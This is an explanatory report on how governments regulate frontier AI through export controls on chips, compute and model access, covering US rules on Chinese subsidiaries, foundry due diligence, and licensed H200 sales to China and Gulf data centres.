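# Regulating frontier AI where chips, computing power and model access are sold

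## How advanced AI is sold, from chip to finished product

Governments regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable artificial intelligence systems of the day, largely by attaching conditions to sales of chips, computing power and model access. Developers buy or rent thousands of specialised chips to build such a system, then sell access to the finished model. A chip company may need a government licence before it ships to certain countries. Some sellers also set their own conditions. For example, a model developer may turn customers away because of who owns them.

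The *upstream* part of this supply chain consists of chip makers and sellers, providers of computing power ("compute") and model developers. A *downstream deployer* is a firm or person that uses someone else's model in its own product or work. Regulators prefer to act at a *chokepoint*, a stage with so few sellers that a rule on them affects nearly all buyers. Most firms further down the chain have no duties under such rules.

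The current controls date from October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, banned sales of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest account of why a government would start with chips. Several of its authors, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI, which such rules would bind.

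### One chip's way to market

Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, is a useful example. Nvidia designs it and pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture it. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) above 90 per cent, using figures from 2021 to 2023. In 2020, TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for chips with the smallest features, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the circuit patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them.

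Market shares that old will have changed, but the concentration remains. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still treats it as what makes control through hardware possible, and warns that the period in which it holds is getting shorter.

Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then buy the chips, mount them (commonly eight to a machine) with memory, networking and power supplies, and sell the machines. More firms compete in this business than in chip design, and a machine can pass through one or two distributors before reaching its end user.

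The machine is then installed in a data centre, whose operator sells space, power and cooling. Some customers bring their own servers, an arrangement called co-location. Very large sites were rare until recently. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Construction has since spread well beyond the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, puts the investment of the largest US cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion.

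Cloud providers keep their chips in place and rent out computing power over a network. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business, but smaller providers also sign very large contracts. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or $80,000 a chip. Tan also describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that remotely used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science.

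Model developers are among the largest customers for rented compute. Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations at the frontier in 2024, and most of the major developers belonged to or partnered with one of the three big cloud companies. A developer can sell chatbot subscriptions or access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. It can also publish the model's trained parameters, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

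Resellers can operate at any of these stages, buying chips, computing power or model access and selling it on, with or without the original seller's permission. The last stage consists of deployers, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a rented model or a hospital that uses one to draft letters. Nobody has a full list of deployers, and Sastry and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every use.

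One company can be both seller and customer at several stages. Google, for example, operates data centres, rents out computing power and develops models. A rule on cloud providers therefore applies to companies that compete with their own customers.

### Why regulators start with compute

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few suppliers make it.

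Large AI computing clusters are easier to detect because of their size. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A machine with eight of those chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before counting storage, networking or cooling. Installations on that scale need permits, an allocation of power and buildings that show up on satellite images. An operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, but the larger difficulty is that seeing the building doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Finding that out requires monitoring how customers use the machines, which raises privacy questions. Ansari reports software that separates AI training from other computing jobs with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who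 disguise their work.

Compute is excludable because only one user can have a given chip's output at a given moment, and whoever holds the chip can cut others off, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict once published because copies cost almost nothing, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. But the power to exclude goes with possession. Nvidia can refuse to sell an H100, but after the sale the buyer decides who uses it. A cloud provider keeps the chip and can end a contract at short notice. A developer that sells access through an API has similar power, which it gives up if it publishes the model. Who keeps possession affects the reach of a control more than any feature of the hardware does.

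Compute is also quantifiable: regulators can count chips and measure them. The US measure of a chip's power is *total processing performance*, or TPP: its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles). An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The slightly more exact figure is 989.5, and

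989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

Multiplying by bit length makes low- and high-precision operations comparable. A chip that did twice as many 8-bit operations a second as another did 16-bit operations would have the same TPP. BIS uses performance thresholds to decide which chips it controls, so a chip's listed performance can determine whether a sale needs a licence.

TPP measures speed, while a model's scale is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in its training, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Dividing that total by the speed of the chips gives the training time. Twenty thousand H100s at peak speed do roughly 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which this cluster would reach in just under six days. President Biden's executive order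 of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, which the cluster would reach in about 58 days. Real training runs take longer, because chips do not sustain their peak speed. Both thresholds also depend on developers' own figures, and Ansari points out that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of verifying them.

The fourth property, the small number of suppliers, makes the other three useful to a government. A ministry that wants to know where advanced chips go can begin with a handful of companies. New competitors cannot appear quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models, unlike chips, high only on concentration, with medium excludability and low detectability and quantifiability. A rule on model access therefore depends mainly on there being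 few developers worth buying from.

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating compute, before models are deployed, because deployment is hard to control. Running one copy of a model takes little compute, so a regulator cannot reliably find every copy, and thieves or foreign states may run stolen ones. The harm from some uses, such as designing a pathogen, would also spread far beyond the place where someone used the model. This is a good argument that rules on deployment are insufficient, but a weaker one that rules on compute would suffice, which Sastry and colleagues do not claim. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute, and a small specialised model can be dangerous without coming near a compute threshold. Critics add that licensing could entrench the largest companies, and that chip controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Defenders of the controls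 answer that China was working towards that long before 2022.

### The terms of US export control

Much of the law on the sale of AI inputs is US export law, whose terms have narrower meanings than in everyday use. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to movements of goods, software and technology. An *export* is mainly a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. Shipping a server from California to Singapore is therefore an export, and selling it on to a firm in Malaysia is a reexport. If that firm sells the server to another firm in Malaysia or puts it to a different use there, that is an in-country transfer. BIS treats goods that only pass through Singapore on their way to Malaysia as an export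 to Malaysia.

On paper, US law continues to apply long after the first sale, but it has two large gaps. A sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if the company is the subsidiary of a foreign parent. Renting out a chip does not move it across a border, so Chinese firms could legally rent restricted chips abroad, and Tan wrote in May 2026 that they were doing so. A US rule on such rentals followed in November.

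A *licence* is permission from BIS for a particular export, reexport or other regulated activity. A *licence exception* is a standing authorisation that lets a seller who meets its conditions proceed without applying. Whether a seller needs either depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the parties. The main restriction on parties is the Entity List, which names organisations that BIS suspects of activities against the law or US national security. Sellers may not supply listed items to these organisations without a licence. The list has traditionally not covered legally separate subsidiaries unless they were also named, and some companies set up affiliates for that reason, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule that would extend the restrictions to foreign firms in which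 listed parties together own at least half. Stakes of 30 and 20 per cent held by two listed companies would be enough, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, in step with the trade truce between the United States and China.

Many of the duties depend on what the seller knows. BIS defines *knowledge* to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. A distributor that receives an order for 2,000 servers from a company with no premises or employees cannot protect itself by not asking questions. But a buyer with a convincing story and good paperwork may leave the seller without such knowledge.

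The central difficulty in applying US law to AI chips is that an H100 made in Taiwan may go to Malaysia without ever entering the United States. The *foreign direct product rule* addresses this by bringing certain goods made abroad under US jurisdiction because of the technology used to make them. The version for advanced computing covers a chip in a controlled category if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself the direct product of such technology. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Since advanced foundries rely on American software and tools, the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip, whoever designs it.

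The rule also has a destination test, which as of August 2026 covered chips that the seller knows are bound for any location worldwide. That wording appears to come from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era scheme for rationing chips by country that the Trump administration suspended before it took effect, so the text is broader than what BIS enforces. Even when a foreign-made chip falls under the regulations, many sales do not need a licence, though the seller must check each one.

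### Four questions to ask of any control

A rule on AI sales may place the duty on the exporter, the cloud provider or the developer, and establishing which is the first step in understanding the rule. It can bind one firm and leave another that does nearly the same business with no obligation.

Under the definitions of reexport and in-country transfer, the duty follows a chip to the next buyer. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, unless it requires them to impose the same terms on their own customers.

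BIS may inspect goods abroad after delivery, but its officers act, as far as possible, within the host country's laws. Tan cites US government auditors who found that the hardware rules alone had already stretched the agency. Ansari argues, more fundamentally, that chip controls depend on someone being able to verify the end use after the sale, notice diversion through third countries and keep restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities.

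Some downstream firms fall outside a rule by design, because a legislature or agency decided that small users pose little risk. Others fall outside because they are in another country, because the rule covers chips and they buy computing time, or because nobody upstream knows they exist.

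## Chip export controls and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

Under the first US chip controls, a seller had to check how powerful a chip was and which country it was going to, but not who owned the buyer. A company in Shenzhen that could not import an H100 could therefore set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and take delivery there. BIS wrote a rule against this in 2023, left its status in doubt in 2025 and reaffirmed it in May 2026.

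### Which chips and buyers the rules cover

In October 2022 BIS set thresholds for a chip's processing speed and for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence for China only if it exceeded both, as the H100 did. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with the H100's processing speed but slower links between chips, and could sell it without a licence.

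A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a criterion. Since then a data-centre chip has been in the top category if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's 15,832. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also in that category if it has a high enough *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips. Somewhat weaker chips fall into a lower category. Export lawyers call the two categories ".a" and ".b", after the paragraphs that define them.

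The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from using them as transit points, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not among the 43.

For buyers in places like these, BIS added a *headquarters test*. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply a controlled chip to any company that is based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based in one, wherever the buyer operates. If a Shenzhen company owns a Hong Kong holding company that owns a data-centre operator in Malaysia, the seller has to trace the ownership up to Shenzhen and apply for a licence. A Malaysian-owned operator could buy the same chips without a licence until November 2026.

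The application for the Chinese-owned operator would probably fail. BIS reviews such requests with a presumption of denial, which it restated in January 2026, explicitly mentioning buyers outside the restricted countries (Federal Register, 2026).

### How the gap opened

The gap began with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. It required a licence for every export of a top-category chip, whatever the destination, and then used exceptions to sort countries into tiers. Companies from close allies could buy fairly freely, while buyers from restricted countries could expect a refusal. Customers in the remaining countries could buy limited amounts. One exception gave each customer a yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP without a licence. In H100s, that comes to

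26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 chips.

The rule also put export controls on the trained parameters of some AI models.

Once every sale of a top-category chip needed a licence, a separate headquarters test for those chips seemed redundant. BIS therefore moved the requirement for ".a" chips from its section on end users to the new worldwide section, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

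Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, that its officers would not enforce it in the meantime and that a replacement would come "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The headquarters test was now part of the rule that BIS had promised not to enforce, so sellers had to work out whether the test still applied. On a literal reading, it still applied to the weaker ".b" chips but had lapsed in practice for the strongest ones. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* describes the test's status as the question that BIS eventually had to answer. Until then, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

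The promised replacement was delayed. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the headquarters test still applied, so sellers needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in restricted countries. BIS reasoned that this requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also applied to servers containing the chips, which is how most customers buy them. BIS took no action against chips already installed, and legitimate data-centre operators could keep using and servicing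 them "until further notice".

Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). They have a reasonable legal case, because the requirement stayed in the regulations throughout and the licensing policy of January 2026 seems to assume that Chinese-owned buyers abroad needed licences. But a seller who had read the 2025 announcement could point to an official promise not to enforce the provision at issue, and BIS took more than a year to correct that impression. Tech Times overstates the length of the gap as 18 months; the guidance came just over 12 months after the announcement.

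### How many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips bought by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A single unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) repeated the figure, but applied it to servers in the article and to chips in the headline. A server commonly holds eight chips, so if the source meant 200,000 servers, the subsidiaries could have bought 1.6 million chips.

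Tom's Hardware also suggests that the loophole could explain a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. That is possible, but US cloud companies were also investing heavily there, and some Malaysian data centres served Chinese customers who rented computing power instead of buying chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of Southeast Asia's growth in chip imports to such rentals. Import figures do not show whether chips went to these cloud companies and data centres or to Chinese subsidiaries.

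NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported only that the number was unclear, which is the safest conclusion. Licensing records would not help much, since sellers who believed they needed no licence would not have applied for one.

### Chips that a foundry makes to order

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and pay TSMC to manufacture it, perhaps through a shell company in a third country. This is harder to police than a sale by Nvidia, which knows how its own chips perform. A foundry's contract may forbid it to examine parts of the customer's design, and BIS accepts that a chip's performance may be unclear even from the design file.

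In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any order that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled level of performance. A customer could order a chip just below the limit, then hire a separate packaging company to build it into a product above the threshold.

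BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the foundry due-diligence rule, reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) it makes with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced technology is a top-category data-centre chip. The 16/14-nanometre technology is about ten years old, so the presumption also covers phone and car chips. BIS chose this criterion because a foundry always knows which manufacturing process it used, but may have to rely on the customer's account of the chip's performance.

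The foundry can rebut the presumption in three ways:

- **The designer is trusted.** BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers could count as "authorised" if they were based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent in a restricted country and agreed to supply information that the foundry would report to BIS.
- **The foundry packages the chip itself**, outside the restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion.
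- **An approved packaging company does the work** and makes the same attestation. BIS listed 24 of them.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS meant authorised status to be temporary while designers applied for full approval. The cut-off was originally 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December. After that, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days from its application.

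The foundry rule's presumption that a chip is in the top category has little effect if such a chip can go to the customer without a licence. The worldwide licence requirement came from the Diffusion Rule, and once BIS stopped enforcing that in May 2025, a foundry could reasonably conclude that it needed no licence to supply a design firm in Singapore with no visible Chinese parent. According to Tom's Hardware, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that the May 2026 guidance did not clarify whether BIS was enforcing the foundry rule, and warned that Chinese subsidiaries could buy AI chips from TSMC. They may have had little opportunity to do so, since TSMC had reportedly sold out its most advanced capacity through 2028.

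BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restored the missing licence requirement and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to send top-category chips anywhere in the world unless the designer is approved or authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which brings chips made in Taiwan under US jurisdiction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

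The November rule also narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption. Designers that are located in a country that already faced a licence requirement, or whose ultimate parent is there, can no longer rely on a transistor count, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). For example, if a Chinese company designed a phone processor with 15 billion transistors, TSMC could previously rebut the presumption by having an approved packaging company attest to the count. That no longer works, and the designer cannot become approved or authorised, because BIS bars companies with a parent in a restricted country from both lists. The headquarters test is therefore stricter for designers than for buyers, because it can now block ordinary consumer chips as well as powerful ones.

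Some companies with no Chinese connection have problems too. Holland & Knight points to Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused several shipments for Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance, but TSMC has not confirmed this. The presumption has covered 16-nanometre chips since January 2025, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* presents that coverage as new. The November rule changed who can rebut the presumption and how.

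### How well the headquarters test works

The test is well suited to wholly owned subsidiaries because it covers every company based in China and every subsidiary below it, including new ones, without having to name them. The Entity List relies on names, and it included about 1,100 Chinese entities in September 2025, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* (2025).

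The licence requirement for AI chips also covers some spin-offs that escaped the Entity List. The United States put Huawei on the list in 2019, and the following year Huawei sold its Honor smartphone brand to a consortium that included the Chinese government. *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025) reports that BIS had never listed Honor. But Honor is based in Shenzhen, so a seller would need a licence to supply it with a controlled AI chip, whoever owned it.

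A spin-off outside China is much harder to catch. If a Chinese company sells its Singapore subsidiary to the local managers, the business has its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese parent. It therefore passes the test, even if it keeps the same staff and works mainly for its former owner. A seller who knows that the chips are for the Chinese company would still need a licence, but ownership records would not show who the chips are for.

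Minority stakes create a similar problem, because a parent is ordinarily a company that controls another. If three Chinese companies each own 30 per cent of a Malaysian data-centre operator, the operator is 90 per cent Chinese-owned but may have no parent. The suspended affiliates rule would add such stakes together, but only for owners on certain US blacklists, and most Chinese companies are not on them. An individual can also own a business without a parent company, so a Chinese entrepreneur who founds a firm in Singapore and runs it from there seems to fall outside the wording.

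BIS has begun to look beyond formal parent companies. The November rule requires exporters to find out whether an overseas data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned *or controlled* by persons in restricted countries. Holland & Knight read this as a broad view of what makes a company an ultimate parent. The rule should catch more disguised relationships, but exporters still need accurate information from the data centre, which may have reasons not to look closely at its customers.

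The test is weakest against an intermediary with no Chinese owner. Such a company can truthfully describe its ownership, buy the chips and then sell them to a Chinese subsidiary nearby. The resale needs a US licence, but the original seller may not know about it and BIS may find out too late, if at all. The intermediary can also keep the chips and rent out their computing power. BIS now restricts this and says its 2023 rule already partly covered it.

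For this reason BIS no longer relies on ownership alone where it considers diversion most likely. Since November, top-category chips have needed a licence to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the seller files the required reports. In Malaysia, sales to Malaysian-owned intermediaries now need a licence, just as sales to Chinese-owned ones do. Intermediaries elsewhere may still be able to buy without a licence, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

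## Chip sales licensed with conditions on the buyer

When a company needs a licence to export AI chips, BIS may approve the sale on conditions, some of which the buyer must keep meeting long after the chips arrive. The United States has recently approved such sales to technology companies in China and to operators of large data centres in the Persian Gulf.

The Chinese case concerns Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. BIS carried out the policy on 15 January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS used to presume it would deny applications. It now reviews them case by case if the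 chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with its memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter meets nine certification requirements.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips sent directly from Taiwan or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still face a presumption of denial. Alibaba can therefore get a licence for a data centre in Hangzhou more easily than for one in Malaysia. According to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, BIS refused applications from Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

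Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so it has to bring them into the United States before sending them to China. This lets the government have them tested and collect its 25 per cent cut. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains that the government collects the cut as a tariff when the chips enter the country. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* lists the cut among the rule's conditions, but the rule itself does not mention it.

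### What the seller must show before shipment

An independent laboratory must test every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. It may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee.

The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them. For each product, the total TPP a seller exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. AMD's sales would not count against that allowance.

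### Conditions that continue after delivery

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons uses or for organisations on the Entity List, and that no such user will get remote access to them. Nvidia cannot see who uses a server in Hangzhou, so it has to obtain much of the evidence from the buyer:

- a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, meaning how it establishes who its own customers are, and of its physical security;
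- a list of the remote users it intends to serve who are based in any of eight countries, including China and Russia, or have a parent company there;
- if it rents out computing power, an assurance that model weights (trained parameters) produced on the chips will go only to users disclosed on the licence, unless BIS authorises more, and that no barred party will get remote access to a model trained on them.

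The last condition extends the control from the chips to the models trained on them. Read literally, it bars a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s without BIS's permission, because anyone could then download them. Alibaba, an approved buyer, regularly publishes its models. An outsider would struggle to prove a breach, since a model's weights do not show which chips produced them.

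BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But the rule does not require the buyer to report on its use of the chips after delivery, update the list of remote users or admit inspectors. Individual licences may require more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called their terms "very detailed" at a hearing in February, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions, he deferred to Trump. Any inspection in China would depend on Beijing's cooperation.

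The most specific public evidence so far that H200s have reached barred users comes from journalists. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Reuters searched Chinese procurement records and found that the university bought two H200s from a little-known supplier in October 2026. The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* puts the price at 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. In January the university's cybersecurity school had also awarded two contracts for seven months' use of servers with eight H200s each.

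No licensed H200 had yet reached China in January, so those servers were either abroad or contained chips that had arrived by another route. The records do not show whether the two chips bought in October came from a licensed buyer or a smuggler. Legal sales make such investigations harder, because finding an H200 in China no longer proves that somebody broke the law. Unlike public universities, private companies generally do not publish what they buy.

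### Licences granted and chips delivered

Nvidia and the government spent weeks negotiating over the KYC condition. Nvidia described itself as an intermediary that could not accept conditions on its customers' behalf, according to the trade publication Capacity. Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter told members of Congress in December that the Commerce Department had shared its draft conditions with the company. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others, and Teter presented their position to US agencies. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

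Nvidia received its first licence, for a small number of chips, in February. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that by May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, and had also cleared distributors including Lenovo and Foxconn. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

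Export licence applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under export control law to publish the data for December 2025 to May 2026 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The table gives the figures for all applicants and for four buyers that the committee singled out.

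| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All applicants | about 3.4 million | 879,868 |

Tencent's approval is for twice the reported limit of 75,000 chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approval also covers Tencent's subsidiaries, so the limit may apply to each company separately.

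All four buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025, before BIS approved sales to it, and the other three in June 2026, after BIS approved sales to them. The list restricts the Pentagon's purchasing and does not ban exports, so BIS could lawfully approve the sales. But the January rule bars sales to military end users, and the approvals suggest that BIS did not treat the Pentagon's listing of Tencent as proof that it was one.

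The vetting of smaller firms looks weaker. BIS cleared a company called New Matrix to assemble Nvidia chips into computers, but The New York Times found no clear physical presence at its listed address. *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban*, Attack of the Fanboy's summary of the Times investigation, reports that New Matrix's owners also had ties to a private equity fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. BIS could have checked this before approving the company, without Beijing's help.

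Few of the approved chips had arrived by the summer. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that the number shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial". The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had told companies earlier in the year to pause their orders. Officials later offered to allow limited purchases for training models, but wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, on terms that kept most of each company's US allowance outside the mainland.

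By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong, according to Reuters sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Holding the chips there may satisfy both Chinese and US terms, since Hong Kong is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

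A stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, which would be only $4,000 a chip. A server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 on the unofficial Chinese market in late 2025, or $37,500 a chip. Nvidia may not have booked revenue for chips still awaiting import, or the sources may have overstated the size of the stockpile.

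On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and expected no such sales in its next quarter. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Most of the approved chips were apparently still outside mainland China when shipments stopped.

### Licences for data centres in the Gulf

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which are much more powerful than the H200, if it met security and reporting requirements. Two senior Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, put the value of the sales at about $1 billion. In a letter, they objected to the human rights records of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia and to both countries' close relations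 with China.

In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a group of close allies, citing the country's help against Iran and its investment in the United States. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* notes that the Emirates is the only member of the group outside the international export control regimes. Exporting AI chips there still requires a licence unless both the recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

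The list includes Emirati government agencies but not state-owned companies. It also covers eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are on the list for only 270 days, until 6 April 2027. To stay approved, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a review that considers their compliance record, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*.

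The November 2026 rule appears to keep this arrangement. According to Holland & Knight, it sets a separate licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. A small American cloud company could use the exception for US-based buyers to supply its own data centre in Malaysia, but would need a licence in Abu Dhabi unless it were on the preapproved list. G42 would need a licence in Malaysia but not in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia has no such list, so Humain still depends on individual licences.

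### What a licence can enforce

The US government cannot simply give orders to a company in Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi, but it can make Nvidia's licence depend on what the buyer promises, and it can punish Nvidia for lying or for knowingly supplying a barred user. If the buyer later breaks its promise, BIS has no practical way to take back the chips. It can refuse the next licence or put the buyer on the Entity List, both of which work by stopping future sales.

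A buyer's promise is therefore more reliable when the buyer needs further shipments. G42 needs them, and its approval will expire on a fixed date unless it qualifies for renewal, so BIS can let the approval end without proving a breach. Chinese buyers have less to lose because their own government limits how many H200s they can import. They can also buy weaker chips that US rules allow, and Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million such Nvidia graphics cards.

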